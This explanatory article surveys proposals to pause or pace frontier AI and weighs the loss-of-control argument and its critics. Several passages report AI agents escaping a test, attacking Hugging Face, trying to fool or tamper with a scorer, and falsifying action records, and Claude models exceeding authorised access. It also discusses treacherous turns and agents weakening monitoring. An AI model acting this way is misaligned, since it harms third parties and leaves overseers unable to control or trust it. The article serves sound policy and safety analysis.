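# Pausing frontier AI development: the arguments for and against, and the dispute over motives

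## What has been proposed, from the 2023 letter to the 2026 calls for a slowdown

Proposals to pause frontier AI would temporarily halt the training of the most capable general-purpose AI models so that work on controlling them can catch up. The idea reached a wide public in March 2023 through *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology. The letter's signatories, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the businessman Elon Musk, asked every AI laboratory to stop training its largest models for at least six months, but none did.

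Since then campaigners have drafted treaties, tens of thousands of people have signed a call to prohibit superintelligence, and two members of the US Congress have introduced a bill that contains both a pause and a ban. More than a thousand employees of the leading AI companies joined the argument in July 2026, and the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, joined in September. These groups do not all want the same thing, so a good objection to one demand may not apply to another.

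### The basic terms

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, together with the training of their successors. GPT-4, which OpenAI released a week before the 2023 letter, was a frontier model at the time, but newer models have since far surpassed it.

Compute is the chips and processing time that developers use to train and run models. People measure it in arithmetic operations, and the figure of 10^25 operations, or ten trillion trillion, recurs in the proposals. Regulators like compute because they can count it before anyone knows what a model will be able to do. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) calls the total computation in a training run a good proxy for a model's power, and suggests that a pause could apply above some threshold.

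Alignment means making an AI system's goals and conduct match what its developers and society intend. Superintelligence is AI that exceeds human ability across nearly all cognitive tasks, whereas artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a system about as capable as a person.

Recursive self-improvement means AI systems doing a growing share of the work of building their more capable successors. If each generation speeds up work on the next, progress could become too fast for people to supervise, which is why all the 2026 proposals from inside the industry use the term.

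### Four different demands

A pause is a temporary halt to training or developing systems more capable than existing ones. The 2023 letter called for one, and so does PauseAI (2024), a protest movement that the Dutch software entrepreneur Joep Meindertsma founded in Utrecht in May 2023.

Pacing, or a slowdown, limits how fast capabilities improve while training continues. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued for this in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026).

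One proposal is to create the option to pause later. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies ask governments to build the monitoring methods, legal powers and agreements that a slowdown would need, and to decide afterwards whether to use them. The title is a little misleading, since the employees are not asking for a slowdown now.

A ban is a prohibition with no end date, usually on superintelligence rather than AI in general. The Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for one on 22 October 2025, and Hardin (2026) gives its full wording in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*. Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas want both a ban and a pause. In *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, they summarise the bill that would impose both.

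| Proposal | Demand | What would stop | For how long | Who would enforce it | What would end it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute letter, March 2023 | Pause | Training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 | At least six months | The companies, in public; governments if the companies did not act quickly | No test given |
| PauseAI, version of October 2024 | Pause | Training of general systems more powerful than GPT-4 | Open-ended | A treaty and an international agency | Knowing how to build such systems safely and under democratic control |
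| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 (Hardin) | Ban, with conditions for lifting it | Development of superintelligence | Open-ended | Not stated | Scientific consensus on safety, and public support |
| *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 | Option to pause later | Nothing yet | Not applicable | An international effort with US support | Not applicable |
| Amodei, September 2026 | Pacing | No general halt; capabilities would improve more slowly | Not stated | Outside evaluators, then democratic governments, then international agreement | Not stated |
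| Sanders and Casar, September 2026 | Pause and ban | Advanced AI development (pause); superintelligence (ban) | Until rules exist (pause); permanently (ban) | A new federal department | Department running and rules in place (pause); nothing (ban) |

### The pauses of 2023 and 2024

The 2023 letter called for a pause of at least six months but gave no test for when training could resume. During the pause, laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety protocols, subject to outside audit, strict enough that any system following them would be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". The letter stated that AI development in general would continue. Nine days later the Future of Life Institute added that the request concerned "a very small pool of actors" and did not affect products already on the market. It also conceded that the letter's wider measures, such as new regulators and liability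 for harm, would take longer than six months. The six months are therefore best read as a first step that would give companies a chance to coordinate. Critics who complained that nobody could solve AI safety in that time were disputing a claim the organisers had not made.

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, also criticized the letter for giving too little technical detail about where a pause should fall. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about superintelligence for two decades, thought six months was far too short and wanted an indefinite halt.

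Unlike the letter, PauseAI's proposal sets a condition for ending the pause instead of a time limit. It would ban training models more powerful than GPT-4 until developers know how to do so safely and societies can keep the resulting models under democratic control. A model would count as more powerful than GPT-4 if it had more than 10^12 parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), used more than 10^25 operations in training, or was expected by its developers to exceed GPT-4's capabilities. All members of the United Nations would sign a treaty and set up an agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. The agency would have to approve each deployment and any new training run above a much lower size, such as a billion parameters. To detect violations, inspectors would track chips, visit data centres and chip factories, monitor energy use and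 reward whistleblowers.

PauseAI accepts that the pause would never end if alignment turns out to be unsolvable. It also accepts that a limit on large training runs will not hold by itself forever, because better chips and algorithms keep making training cheaper. It would therefore consider restricting the publication of training methods and even restricting improvements in hardware. This goes much further than a six-month pause. PauseAI still intends the pause to be temporary, since it names the conditions for lifting it, but readers who think those conditions can't be met will regard the proposal as a ban.

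### The prohibition on superintelligence

The one-sentence statement of October 2025 asks for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until scientists widely agree that the work will be safe and the result controllable, and until the public firmly supports it. Hardin defines superintelligence here as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. The signatories range from Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two of the founders of modern AI research, to the former Trump adviser Steve Bannon and Susan Rice, who was Barack Obama's national security adviser. The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, counted more than 50,000 signatories within days.

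Signatories have disagreed about what they signed. Stuart Russell, whom Hardin quotes, said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures before anyone builds something that its own developers think might cause human extinction. Another signatory, writing in Asia Times, called it an unequivocal call for a global ban and contrasted it with the temporary pause of 2023. Both readings fit the sentence. It has no end date, which makes it a ban in the ordinary sense, but it also includes conditions for lifting the prohibition, so it looks like a licensing rule with a very high bar. Which description is fairer depends on how likely one thinks it is that the consensus will be reached.

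The text does not specify how the prohibition would be carried out, including who would enforce it and who would judge when scientists agree. The policy analyst Dean Ball and others immediately raised this objection, according to the Center for AI Safety, and the writer Scott Alexander replied that a statement of consensus is useful because it gives people a reason to work out the details. Alexander's defence is reasonable for a petition, but a legislator who wants to act on the petition still has to work out those details.

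### The Sanders-Casar bill

The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *AI Data Center Moratorium*, a bill from March 2026, quotes both the 2023 letter and the 2025 statement. On 3 September 2026, Sanders and Casar announced a new bill to ban artificial superintelligence. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) called Sanders the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* presents the bill partly as a way to hold Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to their earlier statements that they would stop or pause if their models outpaced their safeguards.

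The pause would start immediately. Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, reports that it would cover systems trained on 10^25 or more operations and last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence is fully staffed and has set clear rules. After that, companies would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. They would also have to submit plans before development and get approval before public release, according to Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

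The bill's threshold is the same number that PauseAI used in 2024 as one mark of a system beyond GPT-4, so it sits well below the frontier of 2026. The bill would therefore stop work on the next generation of models and also stop smaller firms from reaching a level the leaders have already passed. The length of the pause would depend on politics, because a president could shorten it by filling the department quickly and approving minimal rules, or prolong it by leaving posts empty.

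The ban is permanent, but whether it covers only future technology or also systems that companies may already be selling depends on how superintelligence is defined. In their summary of 3 September, Sanders and Casar define it as a system whose abilities "match or exceed" human ones across a broad range of tasks, or one capable of disempowering humanity. Read literally, "match" includes AGI. On the day of the announcement, OpenAI released its Astra model, which its president, Greg Brockman, said might qualify as AGI, according to Axios. Accounts of the bill the sponsors unveiled on 23 September describe a narrower class. Stan, for example, describes a system that outperforms humans in most domains or tasks.

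The bill would also prohibit what its sponsors call "superintelligence precursor characteristics", a list Casar pointed to. Roll Call describes these as a system's ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceive humans, or modify its own functions. Violators could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". The government would also have to seek international agreements against superintelligence, though the domestic pause would not depend on them.

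Some employees of AI companies have endorsed the bill. But its chances are poor in a Republican-controlled Congress that has struggled to agree on much milder rules, as the Associated Press noted in Fortune's *'It doesn't take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026). The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group that shares the sponsors' worry about superintelligence, praised them but did not support the ban, according to Roll Call.

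### What people inside the companies have asked for

*Pacing the Frontier*, the July 2026 statement, has prominent signatories, including the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, and Amodei. The employees write that AI research may soon be automated, that capabilities could then outpace anyone's ability to understand or control the systems, and that competition keeps each company and country from slowing down alone. They make the modest request that the US government support an international effort to develop the missing tools, so that the world has "the option to buy time". Some signatories would go further. Leo Gao of OpenAI called for an actual slowdown, writing in a personal comment that "we must coordinate to slow down the race".

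People who favour a ban think the option to stop later is not enough. An annotation in *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an online companion to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, advises against merely keeping open the possibility of shutting down AI research. It argues that the situation is already out of hand and may not become much clearer before it is too late. The option is worth little unless governments recognise when to use it before the danger arrives, and the two sides disagree about whether warning signs will allow that.

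In his September essay, Amodei asks for more than the employees did but much less than a pause, and he sets out a three-step plan. Two developments had changed his mind about speed. Recursive self-improvement had begun across the industry, by his account in about the summer of 2026, and in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI platform Hugging Face.

1. Each frontier company gives embedded evaluators, meaning outside inspectors with employee-like access, a continuing place inside the firm. They check whether it keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and examine training as well as finished models. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks.
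2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this coordination is legally difficult, so governments would have to help.
3. The United States and other democracies seek agreement with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators immediately and unilaterally. The other two steps depend on people Amodei does not control, and he acknowledges that some steps may be much harder to achieve than others. He gives no numerical speed limit or end date, but he suggests that even "an extra year or two" before models reach critical capabilities would greatly reduce the risk if researchers used the time well.

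Amodei writes that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". He thinks the 2023 proposal made little sense at the time, and his second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". Some still confuse pacing with a pause. Roll Call, for example, introduced the Sanders-Casar bill as arriving amid "industry and government calls for a pause". Showing that a halt to training would be unworkable is an argument against PauseAI and against part of the Sanders-Casar bill, but it may have no force against Amodei, who agrees.

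Campaigners on the other side have made the same point as a criticism. In June 2026, Amadori's colleagues at ControlAI, which campaigns against superintelligence, published a post titled "Anthropic did not call for a pause" about an earlier statement from the company. Amadori thinks the world must restrict the development of powerful AI, and that rules on deployment alone would not be enough.

The line between pacing and pausing is less sharp in practice than in Amodei's sentence. If a company must wait for outside evaluators to confirm that a model is safe, and they do not confirm it, the company has paused work on that model for as long as the problem lasts. The two policies still differ, because pacing lets training continue unless someone finds a reason to hold it back, while a pause stops training until someone shows that it can safely resume.

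### The argument and the people who make it

Altman and Musk responded favourably to Amodei's essay, but people who study what technology executives write were suspicious. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race it proposed to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public. Amodei is aware of such suspicion and mentions that his company's earlier support for regulation had brought accusations of "regulatory capture", in which firms shape the rules that govern them to their own advantage.

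Whether the case for slowing down is sound is a separate question from why particular people make it. A company or campaigner may be right or wrong about the danger, whether or not they would gain from a slowdown. Whether a pause would give researchers time they could use or simply hand the lead to a rival depends on facts about AI and about rivals, not on who makes the argument.

Motive matters when outsiders cannot check a warning, because they then have to judge how far to trust the person who gives it. This happens often with the newest models, since the companies hold much of the evidence about them. Motive also matters in deciding who should have the power to slow or pause development. Karpf is willing to accept that Amodei's concern is genuine but still objects to letting the industry regulate itself.

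## The argument from loss of control

Most people who want frontier AI development to stop or slow down are worried about loss of control, a state in which people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down AI systems. They put the argument in different ways, but it usually rests on four premises:

1. AI systems much more capable than today's are near.
2. Developers cannot reliably align such systems, or monitor them well enough to catch the cases where alignment fails.
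3. A failure could be irreversible.
4. Safety work needs time that it will not get at the current speed of development.

The conclusion is that development should stop, or at least slow, until safety work has caught up.

The argument does not depend on catastrophe being likely. The third premise is only that a failure could be irreversible, and someone who puts the chance of disaster at one in twenty can accept all four premises. The argument also does not specify how much slowing is enough, so it can support Amodei's pacing as well as PauseAI's halt.

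### How near much more capable AI is

Forecasters used to support the first premise mainly by extending trends in benchmark scores. The newer evidence concerns recursive self-improvement, which would make AI progress faster than those trends imply.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's agents complete research tasks without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports the main estimates. The agents' estimated success rate rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

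That is a fast rise, but the agents still fail at more than half of the tasks that would take a person a morning. Success also depends heavily on the kind of work, with rates of 79% for monitoring training runs but only 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI says humans are still central to AI development, although some researchers now run up bills of as much as $23,000 a day for coding agents.

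METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is an outside attempt to measure how much faster the company's models are improving, which success rates on separate tasks do not measure. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), staff from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about fifteen interviews and went through internal data. On an index that combines many benchmarks into one number, Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

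*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains why a doubling in the pace of progress implies that AI is helping researchers by much more than a factor of two. (Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment.) Models improve because developers use more compute and because researchers find better algorithms. If each used to contribute half of the progress, and compute grows no faster than before, algorithms must improve three times as fast for the overall pace to double. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, output grows with the square root of labour, so tripling output takes nine times the labour.

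Cotra puts the range at four to nine times, then raises it to about ten because researchers who work faster use up the easy discoveries sooner. Anthropic's staff informally estimate their own gain at about twelve times. If that gain keeps growing with each new model, progress could accelerate very quickly. Cotra thinks a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

Each step of this argument rests on a disputable assumption. The discussion under a post by Thomas Kwa, also of METR, covers one of them. If researchers spent half their time on work other than coding, and more of one kind of work could not make up for less of the other, then even instant coding would at most double their output.

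The estimate is also imprecise. Bot Mutiny reports that other methods of analysis gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other developers' models lowered the figure to 1.4. Outsiders cannot check the evidence that mattered most to METR because Anthropic redacted the majority of it, saying it could help other AI developers. METR observed no bottleneck that would stop the acceleration, but Anthropic also redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, as Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

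The METR figure changed the best-known forecasts in the field. The AI Futures Project wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research during that year. In November 2026, the project's forecasters all predicted in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless people deliberately slowed development. The term refers roughly to the point at which a company would rather have only automated researchers than the best human researchers without AI. The forecasters also gave a 35–65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028. Simple extrapolations gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028, while their full model, adjusted to match METR's estimate, gave February 2027.

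These forecasts should not count as evidence independent of the METR assessment, which Lifland and colleagues name as their biggest reason for the change. Their record is also mixed. In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace in the AI 2027 scenario, a figure later raised to 75%. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026) brought one forecaster's date for automated coding forward from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) barely changed the forecast dates. Less than three months later, the forecasters saw a speed-up to which even their most aggressive model had assigned less than a 4% chance. Revisions this large may be a proper response to important news, but they also show that the forecasts are not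 a precise guide to 2027.

Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress in October 2026, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. AI wrote most of its production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes, and the company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. The company credited one model's unusually high score to more compute and investment. In late November, however, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive at the company, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains, The News International reported. It isn't clear how to reconcile the two statements. The companies may differ, or they may be using the same words for different amounts of help from AI.

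The first premise looks much stronger than it did a year ago, though the case for 2027 relies on data from one company, some of it secret. A slower forecast would not refute the premise, because even if AI that outperforms human researchers arrived in 2030, that would still be soon for anyone who expects alignment to take longer.

### Whether developers can control what they build

The main evidence for the second premise is the July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the fullest outside account. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI studying the attack.

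OpenAI was running a cybersecurity test in which each agent had to break into a piece of practice software and bring back hidden data as proof. It launched tens of thousands of agents, which were supposed to work alone. Some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible, and agents with those tasks began looking for ways to cheat. In doing so, they found a way to reach each other. Between 8 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face.

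The agents seem to have carried out the attack mainly to learn how an automated scorer worked. METR concluded that stealing the answers was not the main motive, and within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the answers themselves. However, their reasoning assumed that the scorer would also check how they had got the answers, and they spent most of their effort trying to find a way to fool or tamper with it. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never implemented such a check.

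Some agents recognised in their reasoning that the attack was outside their assigned task, and joined anyway. Some took part in experiments that could make them fail their own tasks, because the results would help the other agents. Agents also researched how to falsify records of their actions, and METR found small-scale falsification in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. The activity wound down after many of the agents' runs ended on 12 July. METR did not know why so many ended then.

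Amodei accepts that nobody was hurt and that the economic cost was "minimal", but argues that a more capable swarm with the same inclinations could have done catastrophic damage. Amodei worries that, six to twelve months on, similar agents might be able to seize control of the whole internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and might cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This extrapolation depends on capabilities rising quickly while alignment stays as it is.

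The incident shows at least that agents can cooperate on a large scale towards something nobody asked for, even when they are only trying to pass a test and have no ambition to rule the world. It also shows that an isolation system can fail without its owners noticing in time.

The same facts can be read more reassuringly, as a serious security failure with a fairly ordinary remedy. OpenAI had set these agents hacking tasks, some of them broken, and one of the models was an internal one that the company itself called "highly-persistent". Better isolation and working tasks might have prevented the incident. The reply is that developers will not always know in advance which tasks are broken, and that agents will meet many more impossible tasks as they take on more real work.

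Milder incidents at Anthropic suggest that the problem is not limited to OpenAI. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. In each case the model's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected the model to the internet. Anthropic searched for other cases, starting from 481 million transcripts, and found none as bad or worse.

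The rate of such conduct depends on the setting, so it is not always as rare as that figure implies. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) concerns a hacking test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. In 9 of 43 runs, or about one in five, the model Mythos 5 went beyond the scope of the test in ways that affected real people and organisations. The institute had deliberately allowed internet access, and the model ran without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic adds to generally released models. Neither figure is a good guide to how often a model would misbehave in ordinary office work, but together they suggest that developers can go a long time without seeing a behaviour and then see it often once the conditions change.

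Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) nevertheless argues that the risk of catastrophe from the company's current models is low. It says the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning roughly the ability to do harmful things unnoticed. It also says that severe misalignment running through all of a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have escaped detection, and that safeguards are likely to limit the harm from any narrower fault that appears only in some contexts. The report acknowledges that it could be wrong, for example if models recognise tests and behave differently in them more often than Anthropic thinks, or if their abilities and inclinations change suddenly as they grow.

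METR's assessment of this argument is probably the most useful piece of evidence on the second premise. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed, as a best guess, that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

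Jurkovic and colleagues based their review only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company could have vetoed publication, though it redacted nothing.

Their reasoning connects the first two premises. If models are safe mostly because they are not yet capable enough to do great harm, each improvement in capability reduces the safety margin. A second review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agrees that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research.

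This evidence shows that developers cannot yet demonstrate to a well-informed outsider that they can control even their current systems, though it doesn't prove that they can't learn to control much more capable ones. Pause campaigners consider this enough because they think the burden of proof should fall on developers. Someone who thinks critics should first show that a system is dangerous will want more evidence.

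### Whether a failure could be undone

The third premise is that developers will not always be able to end an incident and study it afterwards. So far they have been able to do both in every publicly known incident.

One worry is that a sufficiently capable system could make itself hard to remove. It might copy itself to computers its developers do not control. It might also work from inside the company, where agents that do much of the research and security work could weaken the monitoring meant to catch them and pass their aims on to the models they help train. By the time anyone noticed, businesses and governments might depend on those models too much to switch them off.

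The other part of the argument is that loss of control might come without a clear warning. The philosophers Sterri and Skjelbred (2025) raise this concern in *Automation and its Discontents*, while discussing whether campaigners could use AI accidents to win support for a ban. They draw on Nick Bostrom's idea of a "treacherous turn", in which a system behaves well while it is weak and stops once it is strong enough to get its way. If dangerous systems behave like that, good behaviour today is weak evidence of good behaviour later. They also point out that an accident has to be the right size to be useful to campaigners. People who profit from AI can explain away a small one as a glitch that engineers will fix, and after a very large one it may be too late to act.

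The events of July count partly against this. A warning arrived, it was large enough to help change Amodei's mind, and it did no lasting harm. The cheating agents posted tens of thousands of messages, so they were hardly treacherous in Bostrom's sense. But they were trying to deceive an automated scorer, not the people at OpenAI. A swarm that set out to deceive people might have left much less evidence.

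This premise has the least direct evidence of the four, because an irreversible loss of control would confirm it only when it was too late to act. The case therefore has to rest on reasoning about what capable systems could do, and sceptics can fairly ask for each step of that reasoning in detail.

### Whether safety work will get the time it needs

If safety research sped up as fast as the rest of AI development, nobody would need to slow down. AI can help with alignment and monitoring as well as with building new models. Companies also have commercial reasons to do this work, because customers want systems that follow instructions. Sterri and Skjelbred note that training models on human feedback, originally an alignment technique, arguably helped make them useful enough to sell.

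But some safety work depends on people finding out what has happened, and that has been slow. One of the four incidents at Anthropic took place in January 2026, but the company didn't find it until August. Anthropic acknowledges that its first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed the incident. Staff found it while collecting material to share with METR. In the meantime, Anthropic had trained and released new models.

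The July attack raises the same difficulty on a bigger scale. METR's investigators had more than a thousand extremely long transcripts to analyze, so they had to hand much of the work to AI agents that they describe as "often-unreliable". They also missed some of the activity because their data was incomplete. Using AI to check AI may be the only way to keep up, but it works only to the extent that people can trust the AI doing the checking.

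Some leaders at AI companies agree that time is short. Kahn's *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (2026) reports that, on the same September weekend that OpenAI described how AI was speeding up its research, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules. Lifland and colleagues go further and say that companies are not on track to align a superhuman AI researcher. They want an industry-wide pause, followed by an international agreement.

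The fourth premise is that safety work will not get the time it needs by default. This does not establish that a pause would supply that time in a usable form, which depends on what researchers could do with it. The premise also does not specify how much time is enough, so someone who thinks that alignment needs twenty more years and someone who thinks it needs eighteen months can both accept it but want very different policies.

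### Sceptics about superintelligence

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reject the assumptions behind the argument. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* compares AI to electricity and the internet, which took decades to transform the world. They distinguish between inventing new methods, building products, and getting people and organisations to adopt those products. They argue that adoption is slow because institutions have to change how they work, and that it is slowest where mistakes are dangerous. A model can therefore improve very fast on benchmarks without gaining much power.

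They also think the word "superintelligence" confuses intelligence with power. In their view, people are powerful largely because of their tools and institutions, and AI will be another tool people can use to keep control. They argue that nobody would give a system important decisions until it had proved reliable in less important ones, and that a system that interpreted its instructions absurdly would fail long before then. They treat deception by models as a real problem, but one for engineers to work on throughout development and use. They prefer policies that build resilience, making society better at absorbing and recovering from many kinds of harm. They warn that trying to stop the spread of AI could concentrate it in a few hands and leave everyone else more fragile.

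This is a serious challenge to the first and third premises, and it fits some of the 2026 evidence, because METR measured progress on well-specified tasks and not how much the models changed the outside world. But the argument is weakest inside the AI companies, where the developers are the users and can adopt a new model without waiting for cautious hospitals or banks to buy it. Anthropic judges in its *Risk Report* that catastrophic harm from outside customers' use of its models is unlikely compared with harm from the company's internal use. The agents in the July attack had not earned anyone's trust in less important work either, but got out by themselves from a test that OpenAI had put them in.

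Milton Mueller, who studies internet governance at the Georgia Institute of Technology, makes a broader objection. In *The Myth of AGI*, he argues that artificial general intelligence is a confused idea that distorts policy. In his view, its believers wrongly assume that machine intelligence can become general without limit, that machines have human desires such as self-preservation, and that a superior intellect would have unlimited power. Real systems, he argues, perform particular functions in particular settings and need electricity, buildings and equipment that people control. Governments that prepare for an imaginary superintelligence may therefore neglect the actual uses of AI, where ordinary law could do some good.

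Mueller is right that cleverness does not bring unlimited power. OpenAI's agents ran on OpenAI's computers, and however many agents there were, they could not keep working without those computers. The point about human desires is weaker. Training had made the agents that attacked Hugging Face persistent in pursuing a score, and that was enough to produce an attack nobody had asked for, whether or not they wanted survival or freedom. The argument from loss of control also does not depend on the term AGI. It assumes only systems that can do great harm and that their developers cannot reliably direct.

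### Multiplying the premises

Another objection is that the argument requires every premise to be true, and the premises can be quite improbable together even if each is plausible on its own.

If, for illustration, each of the four premises has a 70% chance of being true and they are independent, the chance that all four are true is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 24%. At 50% each, it is about 6%. So a reader who finds each premise 70% likely should still think the argument is more likely to fail than to succeed. People tend to miss this when they hear a detailed story, because each added detail makes the story more vivid but less likely.

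The 24% figure is the chance that all four premises hold. It is not the chance of catastrophe, because the third premise says only that a failure could be irreversible. The simplest reply, that 24% is a lot when the possible loss is irreversible, overlooks this difference. If the chance of disaster were one in five when all four premises hold, the total risk from this route would be about 5%. Most people would not board an aircraft with a 5% chance of crashing, but whether that risk justifies a pause depends on how much a pause would reduce it and what would be lost by waiting.

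A better reply is that the premises are not independent. Suppose there are two equally likely worlds. In one, AI is advancing explosively and is hard to understand, and each premise has a 95% chance of being true. In the other, AI is a more ordinary technology, and each premise has a 45% chance. Averaged over both worlds, each premise has a 70% chance. But the chance that all four are true is about 81% in the first world and 4% in the second, which averages to 43%, nearly double the 24% chance if the premises were independent.

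There are reasons to think the premises are linked in this way. Faster progress leaves less time for safety work, and if METR is right that risk is low mainly because capability is limited, the truth of the first premise makes the second more likely. But worse failures of control are also likely to lead companies and governments to give more money and attention to safety, which makes the fourth premise less likely. Amodei's change of mind after the July attack is an example of this response.

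Narayanan and Kapoor think nobody has a sound basis for estimating the probability of these events, because there are no similar past cases to count and no agreed theory to calculate from. That is a good reason to distrust anyone who presents 24% or 43% as a finding. But it does not make the risk zero, and a government that declines to estimate it still has to decide whether to let development continue at its present speed.

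## Whether a pause would make AI safer

A government that accepts the danger still needs a reason to think that a pause would reduce it. If developers stopped for two years and learned nothing, they would face the same risk when they resumed. Amodei thinks the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense because their supporters had no good answer to the question "what would you do with the extra time?"

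### What the time would be for

Amodei thinks the models of 2023 were too weak for safety researchers to learn much from. Those models could not act coherently as agents or manage significant deception, cheating or hacking, so they lacked the faults that researchers most needed to study. Amodei compares studying them to experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. The models of 2026 do have those faults, and Amodei now calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight". For example, the agents that attacked Hugging Face left a huge record of how they came to cooperate on something nobody had asked for, and researchers can test remedies on similar models.

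People who took the risk just as seriously had already argued about pausing in September 2023. Ben West of the Centre for Effective Altruism, which supports a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, hosted the debate on the movement's online forum. Alexander's *Pause For Thought* (2023) sorts the opinions into five groups:

- A simple pause would last for a fixed period, such as six months. Many participants had signed the letter asking for one, but none of them defended it.
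- A surgical pause would start just before AI becomes dangerous, when researchers have the most advanced models to study, and last about as long as the leading developers' lead.
- A regulatory pause would last until governments had set up an agency to examine new frontier models. David Manheim argued for this.
- A total stop would rule out even supervised development, because a dangerous model might fool the regulator or do harm during testing.
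- Nora Belrose wanted no pause, and listed ways in which one could make things worse.

Manheim thought the participants differed mostly in their predictions and very little in their values. Those who expected alignment to go well opposed a pause.

They also disagreed about whether researchers can do useful work without advanced models. Few people have ever worked on the theory of alignment, which tries to establish in advance how a very capable system would behave and what could keep it under control. A pause in 2023 could have given them time. Belrose thought earlier armchair research, such as Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, had been wrong and had led the field into dead ends. Daniel Filan defended the book, arguing that it was right on some points and roughly anticipated where alignment research went next. Alexander thought Bostrom's theory had been somewhat useful but most of the practical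 speculation looked outdated.

Besides allowing time for research, a pause could have given governments time to build inspection systems, which they still lack. Holly Elmore, who organises protests for a pause, pointed out that if alignment turns out to be impossible, a long pause at least keeps people alive in the meantime.

Amodei's argument also implies that there is never a good time to pause if researchers always learn more from better models. Someone in 2029 could say that the models of 2026 were too primitive to learn much from. The timing of a pause should instead depend on whether researchers still have things to learn from the models they already have.

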